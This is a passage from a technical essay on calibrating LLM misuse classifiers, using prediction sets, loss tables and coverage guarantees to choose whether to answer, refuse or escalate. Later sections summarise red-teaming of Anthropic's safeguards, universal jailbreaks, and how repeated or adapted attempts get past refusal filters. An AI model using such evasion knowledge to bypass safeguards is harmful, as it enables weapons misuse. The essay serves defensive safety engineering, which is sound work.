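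A cautious operator might refuse every request whose set contains a harm category. Another might let the system decide only when the set has exactly one label, and escalate the request otherwise. A misuse classifier has only one benign label, so every set with two or more labels contains at least one harm category. Under both rules, a request with a non-empty set gets an answer only if the set is {benign}. When the set has two or more labels, the cautious operator refuses the request and the other escalates it.

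Both rules need a correction. An empty set contains no harm category, so the cautious rule would answer a request that resembles nothing in the calibration data. The abstaining rule would send a request with the set {fraud, intrusion} to a reviewer, although the service should refuse it whichever label is right.

IBM's 2024 two-label detector of implicit hate speech followed the abstaining rule. With a 90% target, Achintalwar and colleagues measured 90.4% coverage on about 4,000 test texts, and the detector abstained on 38% of them. Accuracy was 0.77 on all texts and 0.85 on those it decided. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so all the coverage errors were among the 62% of texts the detector decided, and it got about 15% of those wrong.

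The gain was also in the less serious error, false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged texts that really were hateful, rose from 0.66 to 0.74. Recall, the share of hateful texts that the detector flagged, fell from 0.68 to 0.66. Achintalwar and colleagues argue that missed hate is worse for the end user than a false alarm. The abstaining rule cannot take that into account because it depends only on the number of labels.

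### The worst loss inside the set

To use the error costs, the operator needs a table of the loss from each action for each category of request. The values in the table below are invented, and their unit is the harm of one over-refusal. The loss from escalation is the same for every category, which assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly.

| Action | Benign | Fraud | Intrusion | Biological weapons |
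|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escalate | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The max-min rule assumes that the true label is in the set. For each action, the operator finds the largest loss over the labels in the set, then takes the action whose largest loss is smallest. The name comes from stating the problem in terms of utility, where the operator maximises the minimum. For {benign}, the worst losses are 0 for answering, 1 for refusing and 0.4 for escalating, so the service answers. For {benign, fraud} they are 20, 1 and 0.4, so it escalates. For {fraud, intrusion} they are 50, 0 and 0.4, so it refuses.

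With this table, the max-min rule is the abstaining rule with its flaw corrected. If the loss for escalating were greater than 1, the service would instead refuse every request with a mixed set, as the cautious operator does.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) show in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* what the max-min rule optimizes. Suppose the operator promises a ceiling on the loss for each request, may break that promise for a share α of requests, and wants the ceilings to be as low as possible on average. This goal is a form of value at risk, a term from finance. If the operator knows only that the sets have marginal coverage of 1 − α, with α below 0.5, the max-min rule is the best choice against the least favourable data distribution. The ceiling is then the largest loss the chosen action could cause for any label in the set, so the actual loss can exceed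 it only when the true label lies outside the set.

Kiyani and colleagues also prove that an operator with this goal can achieve the best possible result using prediction sets. The best possible policy gives each request an action and a ceiling on the loss. For each request, the labels whose loss under that action is at or below the ceiling form a set. These sets have coverage 1 − α because the loss stays at or below the ceiling for a share 1 − α of requests. Applying the max-min rule to these sets does at least as well as the original policy.

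Sets built for this purpose group labels by response. If the planned action is to refuse and the ceiling is 0, the set is {fraud, intrusion, biological weapons}, even when the classifier gives fraud a high probability, because including the other two labels doesn't change the loss from refusing. Kiyani and colleagues' method builds such sets from a classifier's probabilities and calibrates a single parameter to keep the marginal coverage guarantee.

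The guarantee does not limit the size of the loss when it fails. If the loss table's 1,000 for answering a request about biological weapons were changed to 2 or 2 million, the max-min rule would still lead the service to answer every request whose set is {benign}.

### Adding the losses outside the set

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, replace the ceiling with the expected loss, which does depend on how bad the failures are. Their rule, which they call risk-optimal, assumes that the true label lies in the set *S* with probability at least 1 − α and that the rest of the distribution is as bad as it can be. The worst expected loss of an action is then

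worst loss inside *S* + α × (worst loss outside *S* − worst loss inside *S*),

where the bracket counts as zero if it is negative. To see why, imagine an opponent who chooses the probabilities. The opponent has to place at least 1 − α on labels in the set and puts all of it on the worst one. If a label outside the set is worse still, the opponent puts the remaining α there. The service takes the action for which the result is smallest. At α = 0 this is the max-min rule.

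If the set is {benign}, answering has a loss of 0 when the request is benign and up to 1,000 otherwise, so the formula gives 1,000α. Escalating has a loss of 0.4 whatever the true category is, so the service answers only if α is below 0.0004. The table shows both rules at α = 0.05.

| Prediction set | Worst loss inside (answer / refuse / escalate) | Max-min rule | Risk-optimal value (answer / refuse / escalate) | Risk-optimal rule |
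|---|---|---|---|---|
| {benign} | 0 / 1 / 0.4 | Answer | 50 / 1 / 0.4 | Escalate |
| {benign, fraud} | 20 / 1 / 0.4 | Escalate | 69 / 1 / 0.4 | Escalate |
| {fraud, intrusion} | 50 / 0 / 0.4 | Refuse | 97.5 / 0.05 / 0.4 | Refuse |

At ordinary coverage levels, a service that followed the risk-optimal rule would not answer any requests. It would send even a request for a birthday verse to a reviewer. If it had no reviewers, it would refuse the request unless α was below 0.001. Raising coverage to 99.96% would require at least 2,499 calibration requests. It would also put harm labels into many more sets, and the service would escalate those requests.

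### The same choice by average loss

Suppose the invented service answers requests whose set is {benign}, misses 5% of the requests in each harm category and refuses 5% of benign requests. Of its million requests a day, it answers 940,500 benign ones and 500 harmful ones.

| Category | Answered a day | Loss for each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 940,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud | 300 | 20 | 6,000 |
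| Intrusion | 195 | 50 | 9,750 |
| Biological weapons | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The total loss from answering is 20,750, or about 0.022 per request. Escalating the same 941,000 requests would give a loss of 0.4 each, about 18 times as much, so the service should clearly answer them if it goes by average loss.

The risk-optimal rule reaches the opposite conclusion because it allows for the case where the whole 5% falls on the worst category. One in 20 requests with the set {benign} would then be about biological weapons, or about 47,000 a day in a service that receives 100 such requests. The base rates exclude this case, but the rule uses only the set and α.

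Knowing the share of harmful requests among the answered ones, 500 in 941,000 or 0.053%, would still not be enough to choose between answering and escalating. If all 500 could be about biological weapons, the expected loss of answering would be 0.53, and escalating would still look better. That choice changes only when the operator has a separate miss rate and base rate for each category, which is a reason to prefer class-conditional calibration over a single marginal threshold.

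The max-min rule agrees with the average here, but it would do so whatever the losses were. The service should stop answering {benign} sets if one answered request about biological weapons is as bad as about 72,000 over-refusals. An operator for whom such a request is as bad as 10,000 fraud requests has already passed that point, since those equal 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 over-refusals. Escalating nearly a million requests a day is hardly possible, so this operator would do better to lower the miss rate for biological weapons. Lowering it from 5% to 0.1% would reduce the average loss to about 0.04 per answered request, but the stricter threshold would also send more harmless biology questions to reviewers.

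Another difficulty is that Wang and Dobriban derive their rule for sets with 1 − α coverage for every individual kind of request, which no method can guarantee in general. In practice they apply it to sets with marginal coverage and justify this with experiments. Under marginal coverage, more than a share α of the {benign} sets can be wrong, just as the errors in IBM's test all fell on the texts that the detector decided. The rule can therefore be far too cautious for most requests and still not cautious enough for some.

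All these calculations also assume that the action does not affect the true label. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) drops this assumption and gives each action its own prediction set of likely outcomes. The natural extension of the max-min rule is to take the action whose set has the best worst case. The remaining problem is which coverage guarantee would justify this choice. Actions can also affect outcomes in misuse detection, because a refused user may rephrase the request, and nobody observes what that user would have done with an answer.

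### Tests on X-rays and road scenes

Wang and Dobriban compared the rules on chest X-rays with four labels (normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity) and four actions (nothing, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing). They used two loss tables. The original sets the loss of doing nothing for a COVID-19 patient at 10 and the loss of needlessly testing a healthy person at 6. The other multiplies the losses of severe mismatches by ten, which raises the first of these to 100.

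With the original table, the risk-optimal method had slightly higher average loss than Kiyani and colleagues' max-min method but made fewer critical mistakes, in which a sick patient gets the worst possible action. The results were nearly identical when both rules acted on the same ordinary conformal sets. With the harsher table, the max-min method's average loss rose sharply as α grew, while the risk-optimal method stayed stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes. At α of 0.05 or more, the risk-optimal rule also did better than the max-min rule on ordinary conformal sets.

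Results were similar in a simplified driving task, in which the system sees a road image and has to choose a manoeuvre without knowing for certain whether a vehicle or person is close by. The max-min method's loss began to rise at an α of about 0.03, while the risk-optimal method matched or beat every alternative.

These tests support using a decision rule that accounts for losses from categories outside the set when some of those losses are very large, but they don't show that the rule would suit a misuse service. In the harsher X-ray table, the worst loss is about 17 times that of a needless test, and further testing is a safe option with a small loss. In the misuse table, the worst loss is 2,500 times that of escalating, and harmful requests are 1% of traffic.

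### Limiting the rate of severe wrong actions

An operator can reduce this dependence on the loss table by directly limiting how often the worst action occurs. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) does this for medical images. Its method, HC-ROCP, starts from a trained classifier, a loss table, a list of severe diagnoses and a list of actions that would be harmful for them, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma. It limits the share of severe cases that receive a harmful action. For a misuse classifier, the corresponding quantity is the share of harmful requests that the service answers.

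For each image, HC-ROCP tries every possible set of labels *S* and keeps the one with the lowest value of

risk(*S*) − β × P(*S*) + γ × P(severe) × (1 if the action for *S* is harmful, otherwise 0).

Risk(*S*) is the smallest worst-case expected loss from Wang and Dobriban's formula, and the probabilities come from the classifier. Raising β makes the method favour sets with higher total probability. Raising γ makes it avoid sets that lead to a harmful action when a severe diagnosis is likely. With γ at zero, the method is an exact version of Wang and Dobriban's.

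Li and Yu then test each combination of β and γ on two separate groups of labelled cases, using one to check coverage and the other to check severe errors. They use exact binomial bounds and correct for the number of tests. If a combination passes both tests, they certify it. If none does, they report the most promising one without a guarantee. They also test individual diagnoses and don't certify any for which there is too little evidence.

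On the chest X-rays, averaged over ten splits of the calibration data, HC-ROCP reduced severe-action errors from 4.68% to 0.54%, but the average modelled loss tripled, from 0.391 to 1.181. Always taking the safe action would have produced no severe errors and a loss of 2.935. The table adds the results for photographs of skin lesions and three simpler methods.

| Method | X-rays: severe errors | X-rays: loss | Skin: severe errors | Skin: loss |
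|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-optimal, no penalty | 4.68% | 0.391 | 1.84% | 1.478 |
| HC-ROCP | 0.54% | 1.181 | 0.66% | 1.530 |
| Lowest expected loss by the classifier's probabilities | 4.46% | 0.391 | 3.22% | 1.137 |
| Always the safe action | 0% | 2.935 | 0% | 1.249 |
| Conformal risk control applied to the action | 0.30% | 1.360 | 0.66% | 1.216 |

On the skin images, always taking the safe action beat HC-ROCP on both measures. Controlling the action directly, without a prediction set, gave the same error rate at a lower loss. On a third collection, of eye photographs, no method made severe errors, and HC-ROCP had a higher loss than the three simpler methods. The improvement on X-rays is large, but an operator should compare such a method with a fixed cautious action before adopting it.

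The tests of individual diagnoses are the most relevant to misuse. At a 5% limit, HC-ROCP certified the policy for the skin images overall, but not for squamous-cell carcinoma, a rare skin cancer. The calibration data held 42 such cases with no severe errors, but after correction for 336 candidate policies and several groups, the upper bound on the error rate was 21.6%. Even without correction, a 5% limit at 95% confidence needs 59 cases. A service with 42 labelled requests about biological weapons would also have too few to certify that category, and a certificate for harmful requests as a whole would not cover it.

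At a 1% limit, HC-ROCP certified nothing. With 2,394 candidates, it would have needed 1,233 severe cases without an error, but the X-ray data had only 366 for this test. Li and Yu reduced the requirement to 459 by choosing one candidate in advance, which was still more than the data had.

They also added the option of referring a case to a person, with a fixed penalty for each referral, assuming that referral is never harmful. On the X-rays, the average loss fell from 1.080, measured on one split of the data, to between 0.28 and 0.40. With a penalty of 0.7, the system referred 22% of cases and had a severe error rate of 0.36%. With a penalty of 0.3, it referred every case. Setting the penalty slightly too low can therefore overwhelm the reviewers, so the operator also needs a limit on their workload.

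### When an expert call helps

The fixed loss of 0.4 for escalation in the loss table is only right if the reviewer makes no mistakes. If the reviewer lets through a share *e* of harmful requests, escalating a fraud request has an expected loss of 0.4 + 20*e*, and escalating a biological weapons request has an expected loss of 0.4 + 1,000*e*. Refusing a mixed set has a loss of at most 1. Under the max-min rule, escalating {benign, fraud} is therefore better than refusing only if the reviewer misses less than 3% of fraud requests, and escalating {benign, biological weapons} only if the reviewer misses less than 0.06% of biological weapons requests.

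Rules that escalate whenever the set has several labels use the classifier's uncertainty and ignore the reviewer's ability. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) argue that uncertainty is a poor signal for this reason. They pair a cheap safety probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the monitored language model, with a larger and more expensive model as the expert. For a request *x* with true label *y*, they define the delegation value as

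(probability the expert gives to *y*) − (probability the probe gives to *y*).

The value is positive when replacing the probe's score with the expert's moves the result towards the truth, and negative when it moves the result away. The true label is unknown when a request arrives, so they train another small probe to predict the value from the same activations. The system calls the expert when the prediction is above a threshold, which they calibrate with learn-then-test. The operator can either limit the share of requests sent to the expert and get the best performance within that limit, or require a minimum accuracy and use as few expert calls as possible.

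Two of their cases show how uncertainty can be a poor guide to when to call the expert. In one, the probe correctly gave a medical note about a wrist scan a low score for high stakes, but the score was among the more uncertain in the batch. The uncertainty rule therefore sent the note to the expert, which wrongly marked it as high-stakes. In the other, a user asked how best to damage someone's car. The probe was confidently wrong, so the uncertainty rule kept its verdict, although the expert would have corrected it. The delegation-value probe got both cases right.

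Pona and colleagues tested the method on four text collections: conversations about online harm, clinical notes, dialogues between doctors and patients, and exchanges in which a model uses software tools. When the operator allowed expert calls on up to 35% of inputs and the expert was strong, the method was 2.8 points more accurate than an earlier one that sends the expert the most uncertain inputs. With an expert that was worse than the probe overall, the gain was 6.6 points. The method also called the weak expert on no more than about 35% of inputs, even when allowed more, while the earlier method always used its full quota.

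They also checked the accuracy guarantee on 500 random splits, requiring at least 80% accuracy with 90% confidence. The returned policy fell short in 5.6% of the splits, compared with 43.6% when they picked a threshold that met the target on the calibration data. But the method was more cautious. It called the expert on an average of 45.2% of inputs instead of 20.8%, and in about a third of the splits it found no policy it could certify.

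These experiments use text, so they are closer to misuse detection than the X-ray experiments, but their labels are "high-stakes" and "low-stakes" rather than harmful and benign. A worried patient's question can be high-stakes without being harmful. The two labels were also equally common, whereas harmful requests make up 1% of the invented traffic. The delegation value weights both kinds of correction equally, so correcting the probe on a birthday verse counts as much as correcting it on a request about a pathogen. An operator with unequal error costs could instead train the second probe to predict how much the expert would reduce the action loss, and escalate when that reduction is larger than the price of the call. Nobody has yet tested this version on misuse requests.

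### Whether calibrated probabilities make sets unnecessary

A more basic objection is that the operator doesn't need a set. Probabilities are calibrated if events that a model gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a person who wants the lowest average loss has a clear way to use calibrated probabilities, which is to compute each action's expected loss and choose the action with the lowest. A set doesn't show which of its labels is more likely, so such a person has no single best way to use it.

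The three requests from the earlier examples show how this would work. The first results column below uses the classifier's unadjusted probabilities. The second adjusts them to live traffic, because 35% of the requests in the training data were harmful. The operator multiplies each category's probability by that category's live base rate, divides by its share of the training data, and rescales the results to add up to one.

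| Request | Expected loss of answering, unadjusted | Expected loss of answering, adjusted | Action after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse for a birthday card | 2.8 | 0.02 | Answer |
| Letter in a bank's name | 23 | 0.56 | Escalate |
| Question about a bacterial culture | 160 | 0.71 | Escalate |

After adjustment, refusing any of the three requests has an expected loss of at least 0.98, while escalating always has a loss of 0.4. With unadjusted probabilities, the service would escalate even the birthday verse, because a 0.2% chance of biological weapons adds 2 to the expected loss of answering. After adjustment, the decisions look sensible. They match those of the max-min rule applied to the sets with a separate threshold for each category. They also improve on the single marginal threshold, which gave the bacterial culture question the set {benign}, so the service would have answered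 it.

The experiments so far give the objection some support. Kiyani and colleagues compared their method with using a calibrated model to choose the action with the highest expected utility. On the X-rays, this baseline chose to do nothing for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. Their own method reduced this to below 10% at α = 0.02, with a loss of less than 5% in average utility. The baseline's result follows from the table of utilities, although it looks like evidence against using probabilities. Doing nothing is worth 10 for a healthy person and 0 for a COVID-19 patient, while further testing is worth 4 and 8. If those were the only two possibilities, doing nothing would be the better choice until the chance of COVID-19 reached 43%. A hospital that considers untreated COVID-19 a critical mistake should put a much larger penalty in its table.

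Wang and Dobriban's harsher table does that, and with it their method's average loss only came close to that of the calibrated probabilities. Kiyani and colleagues also tested film recommendations, where a bad suggestion lowers utility by up to 2 and a good one raises it by up to 2. Their method recommended 75% fewer films that the user disliked, but its average utility was 15% lower. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the table matched the company's real preferences.

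Kiyani and colleagues accept that calibrated probabilities are the right tool for someone who cares about the average outcome. They argue for prediction sets when people are risk-averse and want a guaranteed outcome with high probability, which is the value-at-risk goal. Hullman and colleagues agree that this goal is reasonable in some settings, such as medical diagnosis. It fits misuse detection poorly, because the operator of a misuse classifier worries most about the rare request that leads to a catastrophe, and value at risk ignores the size of the loss in the share α of cases where that request would fall.

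The better reply is that calibrated probabilities are hard to obtain. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) traces the usefulness of probabilities for decisions to calibration, and derives the rule of maximising expected utility as a special case. That derivation doesn't support using the rule with uncalibrated probabilities. Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of categories. The probabilities only have to be right where they affect a decision, but the misuse table makes even this hard to achieve. The service should answer only if the chance of biological weapons is below 0.04%, so the classifier has to be accurate at that level. Among requests with exactly that probability, one in 2,500 is about biological weapons. To check the figure, an operator would have to label about 25,000 requests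 from that narrow range to expect to find ten about biological weapons.

A coverage guarantee doesn't need accurate probabilities. Checking that at most 5% of requests about biological weapons get a set that omits their true category takes tens of representative examples from that category, instead of thousands of mostly harmless ones. But the operator loses information, because every request with the set {benign} gets the same treatment, whether its chance of harm is one in a thousand or one in a million.

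A human reviewer may know things that the classifier doesn't, such as the account's history or a customer's employer. Hullman and colleagues show that probabilities calibrated only on the model's information can then lead a person to a worse decision than their own judgement would. A prediction set can help the reviewer choose which categories to check first. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from a prediction set. This benefit depends on the sets being small. HC-ROCP's sets for skin lesions contained an average of 6.2 of the eight possible labels, which would hardly narrow a reviewer's search.

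The operator can combine the two approaches. The service can use the classifier's probabilities and the loss table to rank requests by the expected loss of answering, then answer those below a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off can only reduce the number of harmful requests answered, so risk control applies directly to the action. The cut-off of 0.4 is right if the probabilities are calibrated. If they aren't, the operator can use labelled harmful requests to work out how far to lower it. Li and Yu's comparison includes two methods of this kind, which control the action without using sets. Learn-then-test certified policies at the 5% limit on both the X-rays and the skin images, with test losses of 0.954 and 1.193. HC-ROCP's certified policies had higher losses, 1.080 and 1.631, but made fewer severe errors, at 0.50% and 0.47% compared with 0.68% and 1.01%.

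## What a coverage guarantee tells a refusal policy

Once an operator has calibrated a decision rule, they can state a limit, for example that the service will answer at most 5% of fraud requests on average. People who write refusal policies often need other figures, such as the chance that a refused user really was planning a fraud. That chance can be far below 95% even if live requests resemble the calibration requests, which we assume for now. (A miss in this section is a harmful request that the service answers.)

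### Harmful requests, refused requests and answered requests

If the hypothetical service again misses 5% of the requests in each harm category and refuses 5% of benign requests, a day's traffic divides as follows.

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
| Answered | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |
| All requests | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The service refuses 95% of harmful requests, but only 16% of the requests it refuses are harmful. Of the requests it answers, about one in 1,900 is harmful.

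Class-conditional calibration guarantees only coverage, here 95% for each harm category. If the service answers a request only when its prediction set is {benign}, it never answers a harmful request whose set contains the true category, so the miss rate is at most 5%. The rate can be lower because the service also doesn't answer a fraud request whose set contains "intrusion" instead of "fraud".

The 0.053% figure reflects the mix of traffic more than the classifier's performance. If a service had no classifier and answered every request, 99% of its answers would still go to benign requests. Daily counts, such as the five answered requests about biological weapons, are more useful to a policy-maker.

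Over-refusals have no comparable limit. A service that answers only {benign} sets would refuse a harmless letter with the set {benign, fraud}, even though the set contains the true label. A poor classifier could put "fraud" in every set and reach full coverage of benign requests while the service refused all of them. If the service escalates mixed sets and refuses only sets without "benign", 95% coverage of the benign label keeps outright refusals of benign requests to 5%, but it doesn't limit the number of escalations. The 5% over-refusal rate in the table is therefore an assumption. An operator can easily measure the real rate, because 99% of a random sample of traffic is benign.

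The 16% depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If a share *b* of requests is harmful, the miss rate is *m* and the over-refusal rate is *r*, then

share of refusals that are justified = *b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*r*).

The table applies this to the same classifier, with 5% for both errors, on four mixtures of requests. Two of the mixtures come from public test sets that Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones written to sound unsafe, and ToxicChat has prompts that real users sent to a chatbot.

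| Mixture | Harmful share | Refusals that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 44% | 94% |
| ToxicChat | about 7% | 59% |
| Invented service, all harms | 1% | 16% |
| Invented service, biological weapons only | 0.01% | 0.2% |

Precision measured on a test set therefore doesn't carry over to live traffic, and neither does F1, which depends on precision. Artificial Analysis ranks guards by their average F1 over three test sets, so its headline score combines results from very different mixtures of safe and unsafe prompts. It also reports the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe prompts allowed, neither of which changes when only the mixture does.

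A stricter limit on misses barely changes the share of refusals that are justified. If the invented service cut its misses from 5% to 1% without refusing more benign requests, the share would rise from 16% to 17%. Cutting over-refusals from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to 66%. If the service suspended an account for each refused request at the original error rates, it would suspend about five benign users for every harmful one, assuming one request per user. A guarantee about misses can justify withholding an answer, but it is not evidence that the user meant harm.

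### Published error rates

Developers of the strongest safeguards tend to publish refusal rates and the results of attack tests, but a miss rate can't be calculated from these. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that reads the language model's internal activations screens every exchange using little compute, and a second stage that uses more compute checks those it flags. When Anthropic ran the system silently on live traffic, it flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the company's earlier system.

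The team measured robustness by paying people to attack the system, a practice known as red-teaming. In more than 1,700 hours, no attacker found a jailbreak (a prompting method that bypasses the safeguards) that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. In tests of earlier versions, the team defined a serious vulnerability as an attack that got useful answers to more than five of the eight questions. It found 13 in 695,000 attack queries against the older design and five in 569,000 against a two-stage design. Neither figure is a miss rate, because the queries came from people working on a few questions and were not a sample of harmful requests.

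Cunningham and colleagues also set their thresholds in the opposite order from risk control, which fixes the miss rate and accepts whatever over-refusals result. In several tests, they chose the threshold at which a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how hard the system was to break. Their approach suits a company that must avoid annoying its users, but the company won't know what share of harmful requests the system answers.

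When misuse requests are rare, most refusals can be unjustified even at a flag rate of 0.05%. At that rate, the hypothetical service would refuse 500 requests a day. If those included 95 of the 100 requests about biological weapons, 19% of the refusals would be justified. At the older rate of 0.38%, catching the same 95 would mean that 2.5% of refusals were justified.

One case suggests how rare such misuse can be. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging for these chats. Anthropic later had a model search them for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine per million. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate red-teaming accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Staff read those 62 and found no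 clearly concerning misuse. Contractors may not represent the general public, and the search may have missed some misuse because staff read only flagged chats.

Open guard models make far more errors on public test data. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 of them on 79,331 prompts, 54.7% of which were unsafe. The table shows six of these models, and its last column is calculated from the published precision and recall. The paper's charts of the same errors imply higher values for most models, such as 21% instead of 7% for GPT-OSS Safeguard.

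| Guard | Unsafe prompts missed | Safe prompts flagged (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 16% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 23% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 26% | 33% |
| Llama Guard | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 75% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 84% | 10% |

None of these guards comes near 5% on both errors, but the test differs from misuse detection. Harsh and colleagues removed prompts about cybercrime, weapons and financial crime, so the benchmark covers none of the invented service's three harm categories, only violence, hate, self-harm, sexual content and similar topics. Its safe prompts are also unusually hard to classify. They all come from one collection of text with automatic toxicity scores, and about four in five scored between 0.3 and 0.5, just below the cut-off for "unsafe". A guard that flags 46% of these safe prompts would flag far fewer ordinary requests, such as those for birthday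 verses.

Biology may be worse than these averages. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that open guards lean towards not flagging biological threats. One of them, Shieldstral, tied with WildGuard at its best threshold and scored 0% at its worst. Some of these guards weren't trained for such tasks, so the result shows a gap in training more than a flaw in method. An operator who calibrated such a guard to miss 1% of biological misuse requests would probably get prediction sets that include the label "biological weapons" for a large share of harmless science questions.

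### Why no method can cover every single request

Coverage of 95% for fraud is an average over all fraud requests, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of fraud request. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. Similarly, the 300 fraud requests that the invented service answers each day could all be in one language, or all use one disguise, while it catches all the rest.

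A policy-maker would therefore prefer a guarantee for each request *x*:

P(true label is in the set, given that the request is *x*) ≥ 1 − α, for every *x*.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook gives a short proof that no useful method can achieve this for every distribution of requests. The version below uses the birthday verse.

1. Suppose nobody in ordinary traffic ever sends this exact verse. Now imagine a second world that is the same except that, once in a billion requests, someone sends exactly this verse and its true label is "biological weapons".
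2. In the second world, that label is always the right one for the verse. A method that guarantees 95% coverage for every request must therefore include it in the verse's set at least 95% of the time.
3. The method learns about the world only from its calibration set. With 10,000 calibration requests, the chance that the planted verse is among them is at most 10,000 in a billion, or 0.001%.
4. Otherwise the calibration sets in the two worlds look alike, so the method can't tell which world it is in. In the ordinary world it must also include "biological weapons" for the verse at least 94.999% of the time.
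5. Making the planted verse rarer brings this figure as close to 95% as we like.

The same argument applies to every label and every request. The method can do no better than a rule that ignores the request, returning all four labels 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise. Barber and colleagues trace an early form of this result, for numerical predictions, to Vovk's 2012 paper, which introduced the separate thresholds described earlier.

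The proof assumes that every exact request has zero probability, which isn't strictly true of text. Thousands of people may send "hello", and an operator could calibrate on that request alone. But the argument still holds approximately for any request that is unlikely to appear in the calibration set, which includes most requests longer than a few words.

If similar requests have similar chances of being harmful, a method can use data from those near a given request, and with enough data its coverage approaches the target for each request. That assumption is doubtful for misuse, because requests with the same topic and vocabulary can have opposite labels, as HaloGuard's paired training prompts do. An attacker will also try to make a harmful request look as much like harmless ones as possible.

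Barber and colleagues studied a weaker goal, 95% coverage within every group of requests that makes up at least a share δ of traffic. An operator can always reach it by raising overall coverage to 1 − αδ, because a group that size then can't contain enough errors to fall below 95%. For groups of at least 10%, this means 99.5% coverage overall. They prove that no method does essentially better. For groups as small as the invented service's biological weapons requests, overall coverage would have to be 99.9995%, and almost every set would contain almost every label. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes similar difficulties for other weakened versions of the goal.

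Angelopoulos and colleagues show that an operator can guarantee coverage within groups defined in advance by calibrating a separate threshold for each group. The groups can be defined by features of the request, its label, or both. For example, fraud requests in English and fraud requests in Spanish could be separate groups. When a new request arrives, the service tests each possible label against the threshold for that label and the request's language. High coverage on English fraud therefore can't make up for low coverage on Spanish fraud.

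Each group needs its own examples. With ten languages and three kinds of account, biological weapons alone would have 30 groups. At a 1% error level, each group would need 99 examples, for a total of 2,970, which is about as many such requests as the hypothetical service receives in a month. An operator also has to know the groups beforehand and recognise them from the request, which is possible for language and account type but not for a disguise that nobody has noticed yet.

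### Users who try again

Someone who wants a harmful answer may not stop at the first refusal. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>. That chance is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. With a miss rate of 0.1%, it would take 693 attempts to reach a 50% chance.

Real attempts are not independent, because sending the same text to the same classifier again gives the same result, and small changes of wording often give similar scores. With a 5% miss rate, the share of users who get through within 14 attempts could be anywhere from 5%, if each user's attempts all succeed or all fail, to 14 × 5% = 70%, if no user succeeds more than once.

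Users also learn from refusals. Cunningham and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks, strategies that consistently get past the safeguards on most questions in a domain. An attacker may fail thousands of times before finding one, but most of their requests succeed afterwards. Against the older design, red-teamers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimate. Against a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, they found one, after 100 hours. The newer classifier faced only a third as many queries, so part of the difference may reflect less effort. With either classifier, the 5% average is a poor guide to the error rate for a user who has found such a jailbreak.

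Some developers and testers therefore describe safeguards by what an attack costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI says in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that its safeguards aim to make malicious use at scale harder. A coverage guarantee does not translate into such a cost.

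An operator who wants a guarantee about people has to calibrate on people. The ordinary proof carries over if each user counts as one calibration example:

1. Collect users who have sent harmful requests, and label every harmful request each of them sent over a fixed period, such as 30 days.
2. For each user, compute the nonconformity score of the true label for each of those requests and keep the highest. This is the score of the attempt that the classifier found hardest to catch.
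3. Sort the users' scores and take the threshold from the usual position.

If a new harmful user is exchangeable with the calibration users, there is a 95% probability that all the harmful requests they send in the period will have their true labels in their prediction sets, so the service will answer none of them. Calibration needs at least 19 users instead of 19 requests. The threshold will be much looser than for single requests because each user's score is the worst of many, so the sets will be larger. As a rough guide, limiting each of 14 attempts to a 0.36% chance of being answered would keep the total chance below 5%.

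Two problems remain. The operator has to know which accounts belong to the same person, and attackers can open new accounts. The calibration histories also depend on the old threshold. A user who stopped after getting an answer on the third try might, under a new threshold, have been refused and sent a fourth request, which the histories don't contain. This breaks exchangeability, and collecting more data under the old threshold won't fix it.

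### When experts disagree about the label

Every rate so far depends on how reviewers label the calibration requests. Most reviewers would probably agree on the letter in a bank's name, but they may disagree on biology requests. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same work can serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. It also mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

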